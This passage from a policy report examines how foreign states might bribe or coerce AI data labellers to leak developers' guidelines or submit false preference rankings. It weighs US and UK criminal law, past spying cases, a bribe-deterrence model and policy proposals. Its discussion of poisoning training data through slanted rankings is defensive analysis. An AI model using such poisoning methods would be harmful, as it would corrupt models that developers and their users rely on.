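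Hovde also wants officials to look at investments together, because CFIUS could miss a pattern if it considered each deal separately. One foreign fund's 8% stake in a vendor may seem harmless, but if related funds have bought into four vendors that all specialise in chemistry, a government may be trying to dominate the supply of that data.

The paper proposes that Commerce use its ICTS power if a foreign vendor controlled by a competitor country becomes a prominent supplier to American developers, particularly for industry, infrastructure or national security. For American vendors that sell abroad, it proposes closer contact with Commerce, training in export rules and a study of whether advanced data-management software needs new controls. Hovde accepts that Commerce's export-control bureau has no authority over much of this trade.

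These measures would make it harder for a state to buy a vendor openly, but they would do little about a vendor whose American owners are honest and whose project lead has been bribed. An investor that uses a friend's company to hide its identity may not notify anyone. The training in export rules might also be used to warn vendors about recruitment by states, though the paper doesn't suggest this.

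### The case against broad restrictions

Hovde argues against shutting out most foreign companies because American developers need data in many languages and from many places, and without it their models would have blind spots that competitors' models lack. Hovde considers foreign vendors generally safe as long as they gain more from a good reputation than from obeying a government that wants them to supply bad data. Hovde would also rather have Indian vendors depend on American customers than on Chinese ones, since an important customer can insist on better security. That argument is convincing for vendors with a choice of customers, but weaker where a government can threaten a vendor's owners, who may value their freedom more than their reputation.

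O'Bagy, of the technology trade association TechNet, says Congress should give the Commerce Department the money and expertise to enforce its existing export controls before it adds new ones. O'Bagy doesn't mention labelling, but the argument still applies, because officials can't enforce a rule about labelling vendors if they don't know which vendors serve which developers.

A ban on sales to China could also increase the risk of theft. If Chinese developers could no longer buy standard datasets and environments, they would have more reason to steal copies or recruit vendor employees to supply them. A ban might still slow Chinese developers overall, but American developers would need better security at their vendors.

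### Proposals in 2026

Dagher would extend the Justice Department's data rule to "covered AI development services", including environments and experts' worked reasoning, when a vendor supplies them to listed developers. The rule would cover work done to a customer's specification but not publicly available data. These limits are there partly to avoid a free-speech challenge and partly because the emergency-powers law behind the rule exempts "informational materials". Standardised datasets sold to several buyers fit neither category, so a vendor might escape the rule by selling more of them.

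Dagher argues that enforcement would be fairly easy because vendors have only a few large customers and tens of thousands of contractors who could report them. An existing programme pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties in such cases, but only when the penalties exceed $1 million. Vendors also often don't tell labellers who the client is, so a salesperson or project manager would be a likelier informant than a labeller like Katya.

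Politicians have noticed that US vendors supply data to Chinese AI companies but have done little about it so far. In August 2026 Representative Michael McCaul said that vendors wanting government contracts should not help companies that the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies (King 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*). The Pentagon's list limits what the Pentagon buys but doesn't stop private companies from selling to the listed companies. McCaul's condition would make vendors choose between those customers and government contracts. Mercor says China brings in less than 1% of its revenue, so it would presumably choose the government contracts.

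In November 2026, a joint report by two House committees found that American firms "are helping supply the data that trains PRC models" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report groups its recommendations under five headings, none of which mentions data suppliers. One heading concerns "illicit extraction", meaning Chinese developers copying American models through their outputs.

Other proposals deal with related problems. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill that would have the government's standards agency advise companies on these attacks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the United States could sanction China over them, according to International Business Times' *American AI Companies Have Accused Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing* (2026). The ENFORCE Act would let the Commerce Department require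 licences for exporting some AI systems and control Americans' work with AI labs linked to the Chinese military (American Action Forum, *AI Export Controls Balancing National Security and AI Innovation*). Depending on how the department used the second power, it could reach a vendor's experts as well as its software. No bill or rule from 2026 appears to name training-data suppliers.

The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report to the US Commerce Department suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A similar channel for labelling vendors could collect reports of rented accounts, copied guidelines and suspicious offers, which competing vendors would never share with each other directly. To attract many reports, the government would probably have to promise not to penalise vendors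 that paid a North Korean by mistake and reported it promptly.

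## Do prosecutions deter people whom a state recruits?

Prosecution can probably deter a labeller who lives within reach of the police and thinks discovery is likely. It does little to deter one who lives out of reach or whose family a state has threatened, and it rarely affects the state. The threat of prosecution is more credible against theft than against sabotage, because most of the relevant offences punish people for taking information, and a labeller who submits false rankings does not take any. No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone with corrupting training data for a state, so the evidence comes from other kinds of case.

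### Selling a developer's instructions

The likely American charge against a labeller who sells photographs of a developer's guidelines to a foreign intelligence officer is economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison under a 1996 law. The older espionage laws protect national defence information, which labelling guidelines rarely contain. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the labeller took a trade secret and intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government or its agent. If the officer had posed as a researcher for a rival company, the labeller might truthfully claim not to have known, and prosecutors would have to charge ordinary trade-secret theft, which carries up to ten years. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of both offences over files about the company's AI data centres, so juries can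 accept that AI know-how is a trade secret.

Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Guidelines on a restricted system would probably qualify, but guidelines in an open Google Doc, like Scale AI's, might not. If a vendor is careless, the case against someone who stole from it could therefore fail.

Wire fraud means using the telephone or internet in a scheme to get money or property by deception, and it carries up to 20 years in prison. The Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that a company's confidential information counts as its property, so a labeller who promised secrecy and then sold the guidelines could face this charge too.

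Computer-crime law is of limited use against recruited labellers. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that people don't break the federal law on unauthorised access by misusing records they have permission to open. The case involved a Georgia police officer who had agreed to look up a licence plate for about $5,000. Labellers have permission to read the guidelines, so they would commit this offence only by getting into somebody else's project.

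### Proving that a ranking was dishonest

A labeller who takes money to mark the wrong answers as better can claim to have preferred those answers. On the border dispute in the earlier examples, many honest people would prefer the same ones. The developer's checks may show that the labels are unusual but not why the labeller chose them.

Wire fraud could still apply, because the labeller took wages for honest rankings and didn't supply them. The Supreme Court made this easier in 2025 when it ruled that lying to obtain a contract can be fraud even if the victim loses no money. Prosecutors would have to prove that the labeller lied, but not that the labels had damaged a model.

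Prosecutors could also use honest-services fraud, the charge in the football cases. In *United States v. Michael Kail* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a former Netflix executive's fraud convictions on this theory alone. But Kail ran a department, unlike a short-term labeller, and the offence depends on a duty of loyalty. The Supreme Court has narrowed the sources of that duty without giving a test for when it exists, according to the blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement.

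A labeller who deliberately enters false labels could be charged with computer damage, though no court appears to have ruled on whether the offence applies. It is a crime to send information to a computer and intentionally damage it without permission, and "damage" includes impairing the integrity of data or a program. A false label arguably does that to a dataset, and then to the model trained on it. The defence would reply that the labeller was allowed to enter the answers they gave, and that a few hundred false comparisons in 50,000 had no measurable effect.

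The foreign-agent offence does not require prosecutors to prove that a labeller was dishonest. Section 951 of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who "acts in the United States as an agent of a foreign government" without first notifying the Attorney General. Under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), prosecutors must prove that the person acted, did so under a foreign government's direction or control, and failed to give notice. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. A labeller in California who agreed to rank answers as a foreign government instructed could be guilty even if each ranking looked defensible. Prosecutors would still need evidence of the agreement, such as messages or payments.

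Section 951 doesn't cover a labeller who carries out a state's instructions in Nairobi. Since February 2025, Justice Department policy has also limited charges under the section to conduct resembling traditional espionage. Paid sabotage probably qualifies, but doing a few favours for a consulate might not.

### Britain's offence of taking a spy's money

Section 17 of Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to accept a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service if the recipient knows, or reasonably ought to know, where it came from. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or ten for agreeing to accept a benefit. Prosecutors don't have to prove what the labeller did in return, and the words "ought to know" help them when the intelligence officer's cover was thin.

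Courts have already convicted low-level recruits of this offence. In 2025 Jake Reeves was sentenced to 12 years for it and for arson, after he helped to find men to set fire to a London warehouse that held aid for Ukraine. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, was behind the attack.

When conduct takes place entirely outside Britain, section 17 mainly covers British nationals and residents, so it would not cover a Kenyan in Nairobi who worked on a Google DeepMind project. Section 2, on obtaining trade secrets for a foreign power, can apply abroad if a British person or company holds the secret. Section 12, on sabotage, also applies abroad and carries a life sentence. Its definition of damage includes making something less reliable, which describes a poisoned model quite well. But prosecutors would have to prove that the labeller acted for a purpose they knew, or should have known,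 was against Britain's safety or interests, and a few slanted comparisons would be weak evidence of that.

| Offence | Selling guidelines | Submitting false rankings | Labeller who never leaves Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economic espionage | Yes, if the vendor protected them | No | Only if part of the offence happened in the US |
| US foreign-agent offence | Yes | Yes | No |
| US wire fraud | Yes | Yes, with proof of dishonesty | Possibly, if American communications were central |
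| US computer damage | No | Untested | Possibly, if the damaged computer serves American commerce |
| UK trade secrets (section 2) | Yes | No | Yes, if the secret is British-held |
| UK benefits from a foreign service (section 17) | Yes | Yes | No, unless a British national or resident |
| UK sabotage (section 12) | No | Possibly | Yes |

The two offences that best fit false rankings punish the labeller's relationship with the foreign government, regardless of the labels themselves. Neither covers ordinary foreign labellers working abroad, where many labellers are. Prosecuting them would depend on local law, and anti-bribery statutes cover them in Kenya but not in India or the Philippines.

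### The two Twitter employees

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. According to the Ninth Circuit, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince, gave Abouammo a watch in December 2014 and discussed an anonymous Twitter account that mocked the royal family. Abouammo later tried to sell the watch for $42,000. He repeatedly opened the account's private details, including its owner's email address and telephone number. The adviser sent him $300,000 in three transfers, the first to a new Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father.

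Investigators never recovered the two men's WhatsApp messages, and the trial judge acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that Abouammo had passed anything on. But Twitter's logs showed which accounts he had opened and when, and the timing of the payments matched that activity. In 2022 the jury convicted him on six counts, including acting as a foreign agent, fraud and money laundering, and acquitted him on five other fraud counts. Similar logs at a vendor would be good evidence of a leak, but for a false ranking they would show only which answer the labeller chose.

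The judge sentenced him to 42 months, well below the guideline range of 70 to 87 months, and ordered him to forfeit $242,000, about $100,000 less than the combined value of the transfers and the watch. In December 2024 the appeals court upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentencing because the trial court had used an outdated measure of the victims' loss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024).

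In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. United States* (2026) unanimously overturned Abouammo's conviction for making a false invoice to explain the money. He had made it on his computer while two FBI agents waited downstairs at his house in Seattle. The Court ruled that the trial should have taken place in Washington state instead of California. The decision left his foreign-agent and fraud convictions in place. The courts were still dealing with his case more than 11 years after the first payment.

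The other employee, Ali Alzabarah, met the same adviser in May 2015 and then repeatedly opened the same account. When Twitter questioned him, he fled with his family to Saudi Arabia, where he got a job at the crown prince's foundation. American prosecutors charged him in 2019 but cannot bring him to court. A labeller considering a state's offer could conclude from these two cases that what matters is leaving in time. Alzabarah's escape also gives vendors a reason to call the police before they confront a suspect.

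### The OpenAI engineer

The charge against the OpenAI engineer is unproven. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder on 30 September 2026, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say a hidden camera later filmed him checking a device. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket.

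Prosecutors charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications. The charge carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, and he pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). It would not cover a labeller who photographs a screen, because that involves no speech.

Prosecutors alleged the Saudi connection in a memo asking the court to keep the engineer in jail. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the royal family, who wanted him to join a Saudi AI project. He allegedly answered that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors also said a Saudi military official had bought the engineer's wife and baby business-class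 tickets out of the country. His lawyers say that the official is related to his wife by marriage and that she left because of a visa problem. One of them called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, 2026).

Judge Alex Tse first kept the Saudi engineer in the OpenAI case in custody because of a "significant" risk that he would not return to court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November, Tse ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond. The judge remarked that the case did not, for the moment, involve a "spy story", as Deccan Chronicle reports in *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The complaint doesn't allege spying. Prosecutors have warned of "additional serious charges", but no news report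 appears to have described any by early December.

A foreign-agent charge would require proof that the engineer acted under foreign direction, and a foreign royal who offered him a job did not necessarily tell him to record anyone. If prosecutors can't yet prove direction with a device, a camera and months of messages, they would find it even harder with a labeller whose only known act was to choose one answer over another. The alleged remark about stock also suggests how strongly deferred pay can tie an employee to a company, and labellers usually have nothing like it.

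### The former CIA analyst

Prosecutors sometimes drop cases of this kind. In July 2024 a grand jury indicted Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst and White House official, under the Foreign Agents Registration Act for failing to register as an agent of South Korea and conspiring to do so. The Act mainly concerns political and publicity work and fits labelling poorly. On 13 October 2026 the government agreed to suspend the prosecution for 12 months. Korea Pro's *Sue Mi Terry deal limits scrutiny of South Korean intelligence in Washington* (2026) gives a trial date two weeks later. The government will drop the charges after the 12 months if Terry has kept to restrictions on her travel and contacts, according to The Korea Times' *US to drop S. Korea intelligence case against ex-CIA analyst* (2026).

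Terry maintains her innocence and admitted no wrongdoing, but she agreed that she had shared notes from an off-the-record meeting with the Secretary of State and had accepted handbags and coats worth about $9,245 from South Korea's intelligence service. Prosecutors' only explanation was that the deal best served both sides, according to the Associated Press report *US halts prosecution of former CIA analyst* (ABC News, 2026).

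Someone deciding whether to accept gifts from an intelligence service could reasonably conclude from this that prison is less likely than the statute suggests. It is hard to know whether they would, because South Korea is an ally and the government might treat China's or Russia's agents differently. Two years under indictment are also a punishment of a sort. In Britain, the gifts would have been a central question under section 17.

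### North Korea's American helpers

Courts have been harsher with Americans who help North Korean remote workers. Christina Chapman, who ran the Arizona laptop farm mentioned earlier, pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy, identity theft and money laundering offences, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. DomainTools' *From Laptops to Laundromats* (2025) describes another alleged organiser, Kejia Wang of New Jersey, who set up front companies to receive the workers' wages. According to its summary of court filings, Wang helped launder more than $5 million and moved $218,000 and $412,000 into two of his own accounts.

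Prosecutors in these cases did not need to prove espionage, because they could show that the helpers had lied to employers about who was doing the work. Such a lie is much easier to prove than a worker's dishonest use of judgement. An American who rents out a labelling account tells the same kind of lie, and could face a fraud charge without knowing that the renter worked for a state.

Prosecutors can also reach account sellers abroad. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website that supplied North Koreans with other people's identities for freelance platforms. Poland arrested him in 2024 and extradited him to the United States, where he pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years in prison. The North Koreans who use such services rarely face trial, because they work in countries that won't extradite them.

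These sentences haven't ended the trade. American prosecutors announced another set of cases in October 2026. But continued prosecutions are poor evidence for or against deterrence, because some of the people in those cases may have started before Chapman's sentence or never heard of her, and nobody can count the people who read about her and declined an offer.

### When is a bribe worth taking?

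Economists usually treat the decision as a comparison. A worker who thinks only about money refuses a bribe when it is smaller than the chance of discovery times everything discovery would cost, including future pay. In symbols, the worker refuses when

B < p × (q × S + W)

B is the bribe, p is the chance of discovery, and q is the chance that discovery leads to prison. S is what the worker would pay to avoid prison, and W is the pay the worker would lose if dismissed.

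Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labellers each earn $55 an hour, have a 10% chance of discovery and would pay $500,000 to avoid prison. One lives in California, where discovery leads to prison half the time (q = 0.5). The other lives in a country that will neither prosecute nor extradite (q = 0). The table shows the smallest bribe worth taking for each of them, depending on how much work is left.

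| | Six months of work left (W = $57,200) | Two days of work left (W = $880) |
|---|---|---|
| Within reach (q = 50%) | $30,720 | $25,088 |
| Out of reach (q = 0) | $5,720 | $88 |

The law accounts for most of the difference between the two labellers. The Californian would refuse $5,000 with either six months or two days of work left. The labeller beyond the reach of prosecutors would only just refuse it with six months left, and would take it with two days left. Where prosecutors have no power, steady work is the main deterrent. At $2 an hour, six months of work is worth only $2,080, and the smallest bribe worth taking is $208, close to the alleged price of one Coinbase photograph.

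The smallest bribe worth taking for the Californian also depends on what the officer wants. Suppose the labeller only has to lie about a few chosen comparisons, which cuts the chance of discovery to 1%, and can claim that those answers were honest judgements, which cuts the chance of prison after discovery to 10%. With six months of work left, the smallest bribe worth taking falls from $30,720 to $1,072. A long maximum sentence therefore does little to deter sabotage that is very hard to detect or prove.

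Real people aren't this calculating. Many would refuse any sum out of loyalty to their colleagues or dislike of the government offering it, and others would accept a bad bargain because they need rent money soon. The model is more useful for seeing which changes would matter than for predicting what any one labeller would do.

### Why threats break the model

In the model, a labeller who refuses a bribe loses only the bribe, but she may lose a great deal more by refusing a threat. For example, an officer might tell the Californian that her father, who lives under the officer's government, will go to prison unless she helps. If she would pay $500,000 to keep him free and thinks there is a 20% chance that the officer will carry out the threat, refusing has an expected cost of $100,000. The expected cost of cooperating is $30,720. Doubling the value she puts on avoiding prison raises that to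 $55,720, which is still too low to change her decision. In this case, a longer sentence would punish a victim of coercion more harshly without deterring her.

Severe penalties can help a state's recruiting officer. Once a labeller has handed over one file, the officer can threaten to report her to the police if she stops. A promise not to prosecute people who come forward early would weaken that threat, and would probably prevent more harm than longer sentences, at least for labellers who never wanted to help.

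The defence of duress offers limited protection to people whom a state coerces. American courts generally require an immediate threat of death or serious injury and no reasonable way to escape it. In 1984 the Ninth Circuit let a Colombian taxi driver put this defence to a jury after drug traffickers had threatened his wife and small child. A warning that a parent will lose a pension, or go to prison next year, probably wouldn't qualify, and prosecutors could ask why a labeller in California hadn't called the FBI.

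### Why the sponsoring state rarely pays

An officer who recruits a labeller can usually stay in their own country, where the police are unlikely to arrest someone working for their own government. Occasionally one travels and is caught. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, in 2018 and extradited him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to 20 years for trying to steal aviation secrets. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024, along with Ji Chaoqun, a recruit whom a jury had convicted under section 951. People who expect a state to bargain for their release expect to serve less of their sentence, but a state may not do so for a labeller it recruited online.

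Suing the sponsoring government is difficult too. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit dismissed an American businessman's claim that Qatar had hacked his emails, because foreign states are generally immune from such suits. Governments can also impose sanctions or expel diplomats, but whether they do depends on their wider relationship with the sponsor. The United States does not appear to have publicly penalised Saudi Arabia for recruiting Twitter employees. In the model, p and S are therefore both close to zero for the sponsor. If a labeller goes to prison, the sponsor loses only the bribe and perhaps a few months' work.

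### Does certainty or severity deter more?

Most criminologists think the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found good evidence that people respond to a visible risk of arrest, but little evidence that making long sentences longer prevents much crime. One explanation is that people care less about a year in prison a decade away than about one that starts next month. Abouammo's case suggests that punishment for this kind of crime can be slow.

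Harsher sentences do have some deterrent effect. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2007 that California's "three strikes" law, which set a sentence of at least 25 years for a third felony after two serious convictions, cut arrests among people with two such convictions by 17% to 20%. A better test came in 2006, when Italy released thousands of prisoners early. Anyone who committed another serious crime within five years had to serve the rest of the old sentence as well as the new one. Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Giovanni Vertova found that each extra month left on the old sentence reduced reoffending by about 1.3%. These people knew exactly what they faced, which is rarely true of someone considering a first offence.

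The bigger problem for labelling may be that workers don't know what the punishments are. In a 2005 study, Gary Kleck and colleagues surveyed residents of large American counties and found almost no relationship between actual levels of punishment and what people believed them to be. A labeller in Manila who has never heard of section 951 can't be deterred by it. A vendor could reduce this problem at little cost by telling new labellers what has happened to people who sold access.

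Most of these studies deal with theft, drugs and violence, and none is about spies. A well-educated labeller with no criminal record might fear prison more than a repeat offender does. But the model gives a separate reason to prefer a greater certainty of being caught over harsher punishment. Doubling the chance of discovery doubles all four figures in the table, because the worker is more likely to lose both liberty and pay, whereas doubling the fear of prison raises only the two figures for the Californian. For developers, this means better access logs and random identity checks would probably deter more people than a tougher statute.

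### Do indictments change what states do?

The United States has often charged foreign officers it has little hope of arresting. Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams argued in *Lawfare* in 2018 that this strategy had failed against Chinese hackers. Thefts had continued, almost no defendants had come to trial, and in their view the charges mostly showed how little else the United States was prepared to do.

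John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division when it charged five Chinese military officers in 2014, sees more value in the approach. He credits the charges with helping to secure Xi Jinping's promise in September 2015 that China would not steal companies' secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that successful intrusions by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen since mid-2014. This is the best evidence for the approach's defenders, but it is ambiguous because China was reorganising its military at the time, the United States was also threatening sanctions, and FireEye could count only the intrusions it noticed. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

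The North Korean cases are closer to labelling. Google's threat researchers reported in April 2025 that the workers were finding it harder to get and keep American jobs, partly because of indictments and publicity, and were applying to more companies in Europe. Extortion by newly fired workers also rose as American enforcement intensified. The charges therefore seem to have changed how the workers operated without stopping them, and some employers suffered from the change.

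An indictment can help even if the recruiting officer is never tried. Officers under indictment have to avoid countries that might extradite them, which makes it harder to meet recruits in person. The charges can also describe how the officer approached people and what cover story he used. This would make labellers at a vendor more likely to recognise a similar message, but only if someone told them about it.
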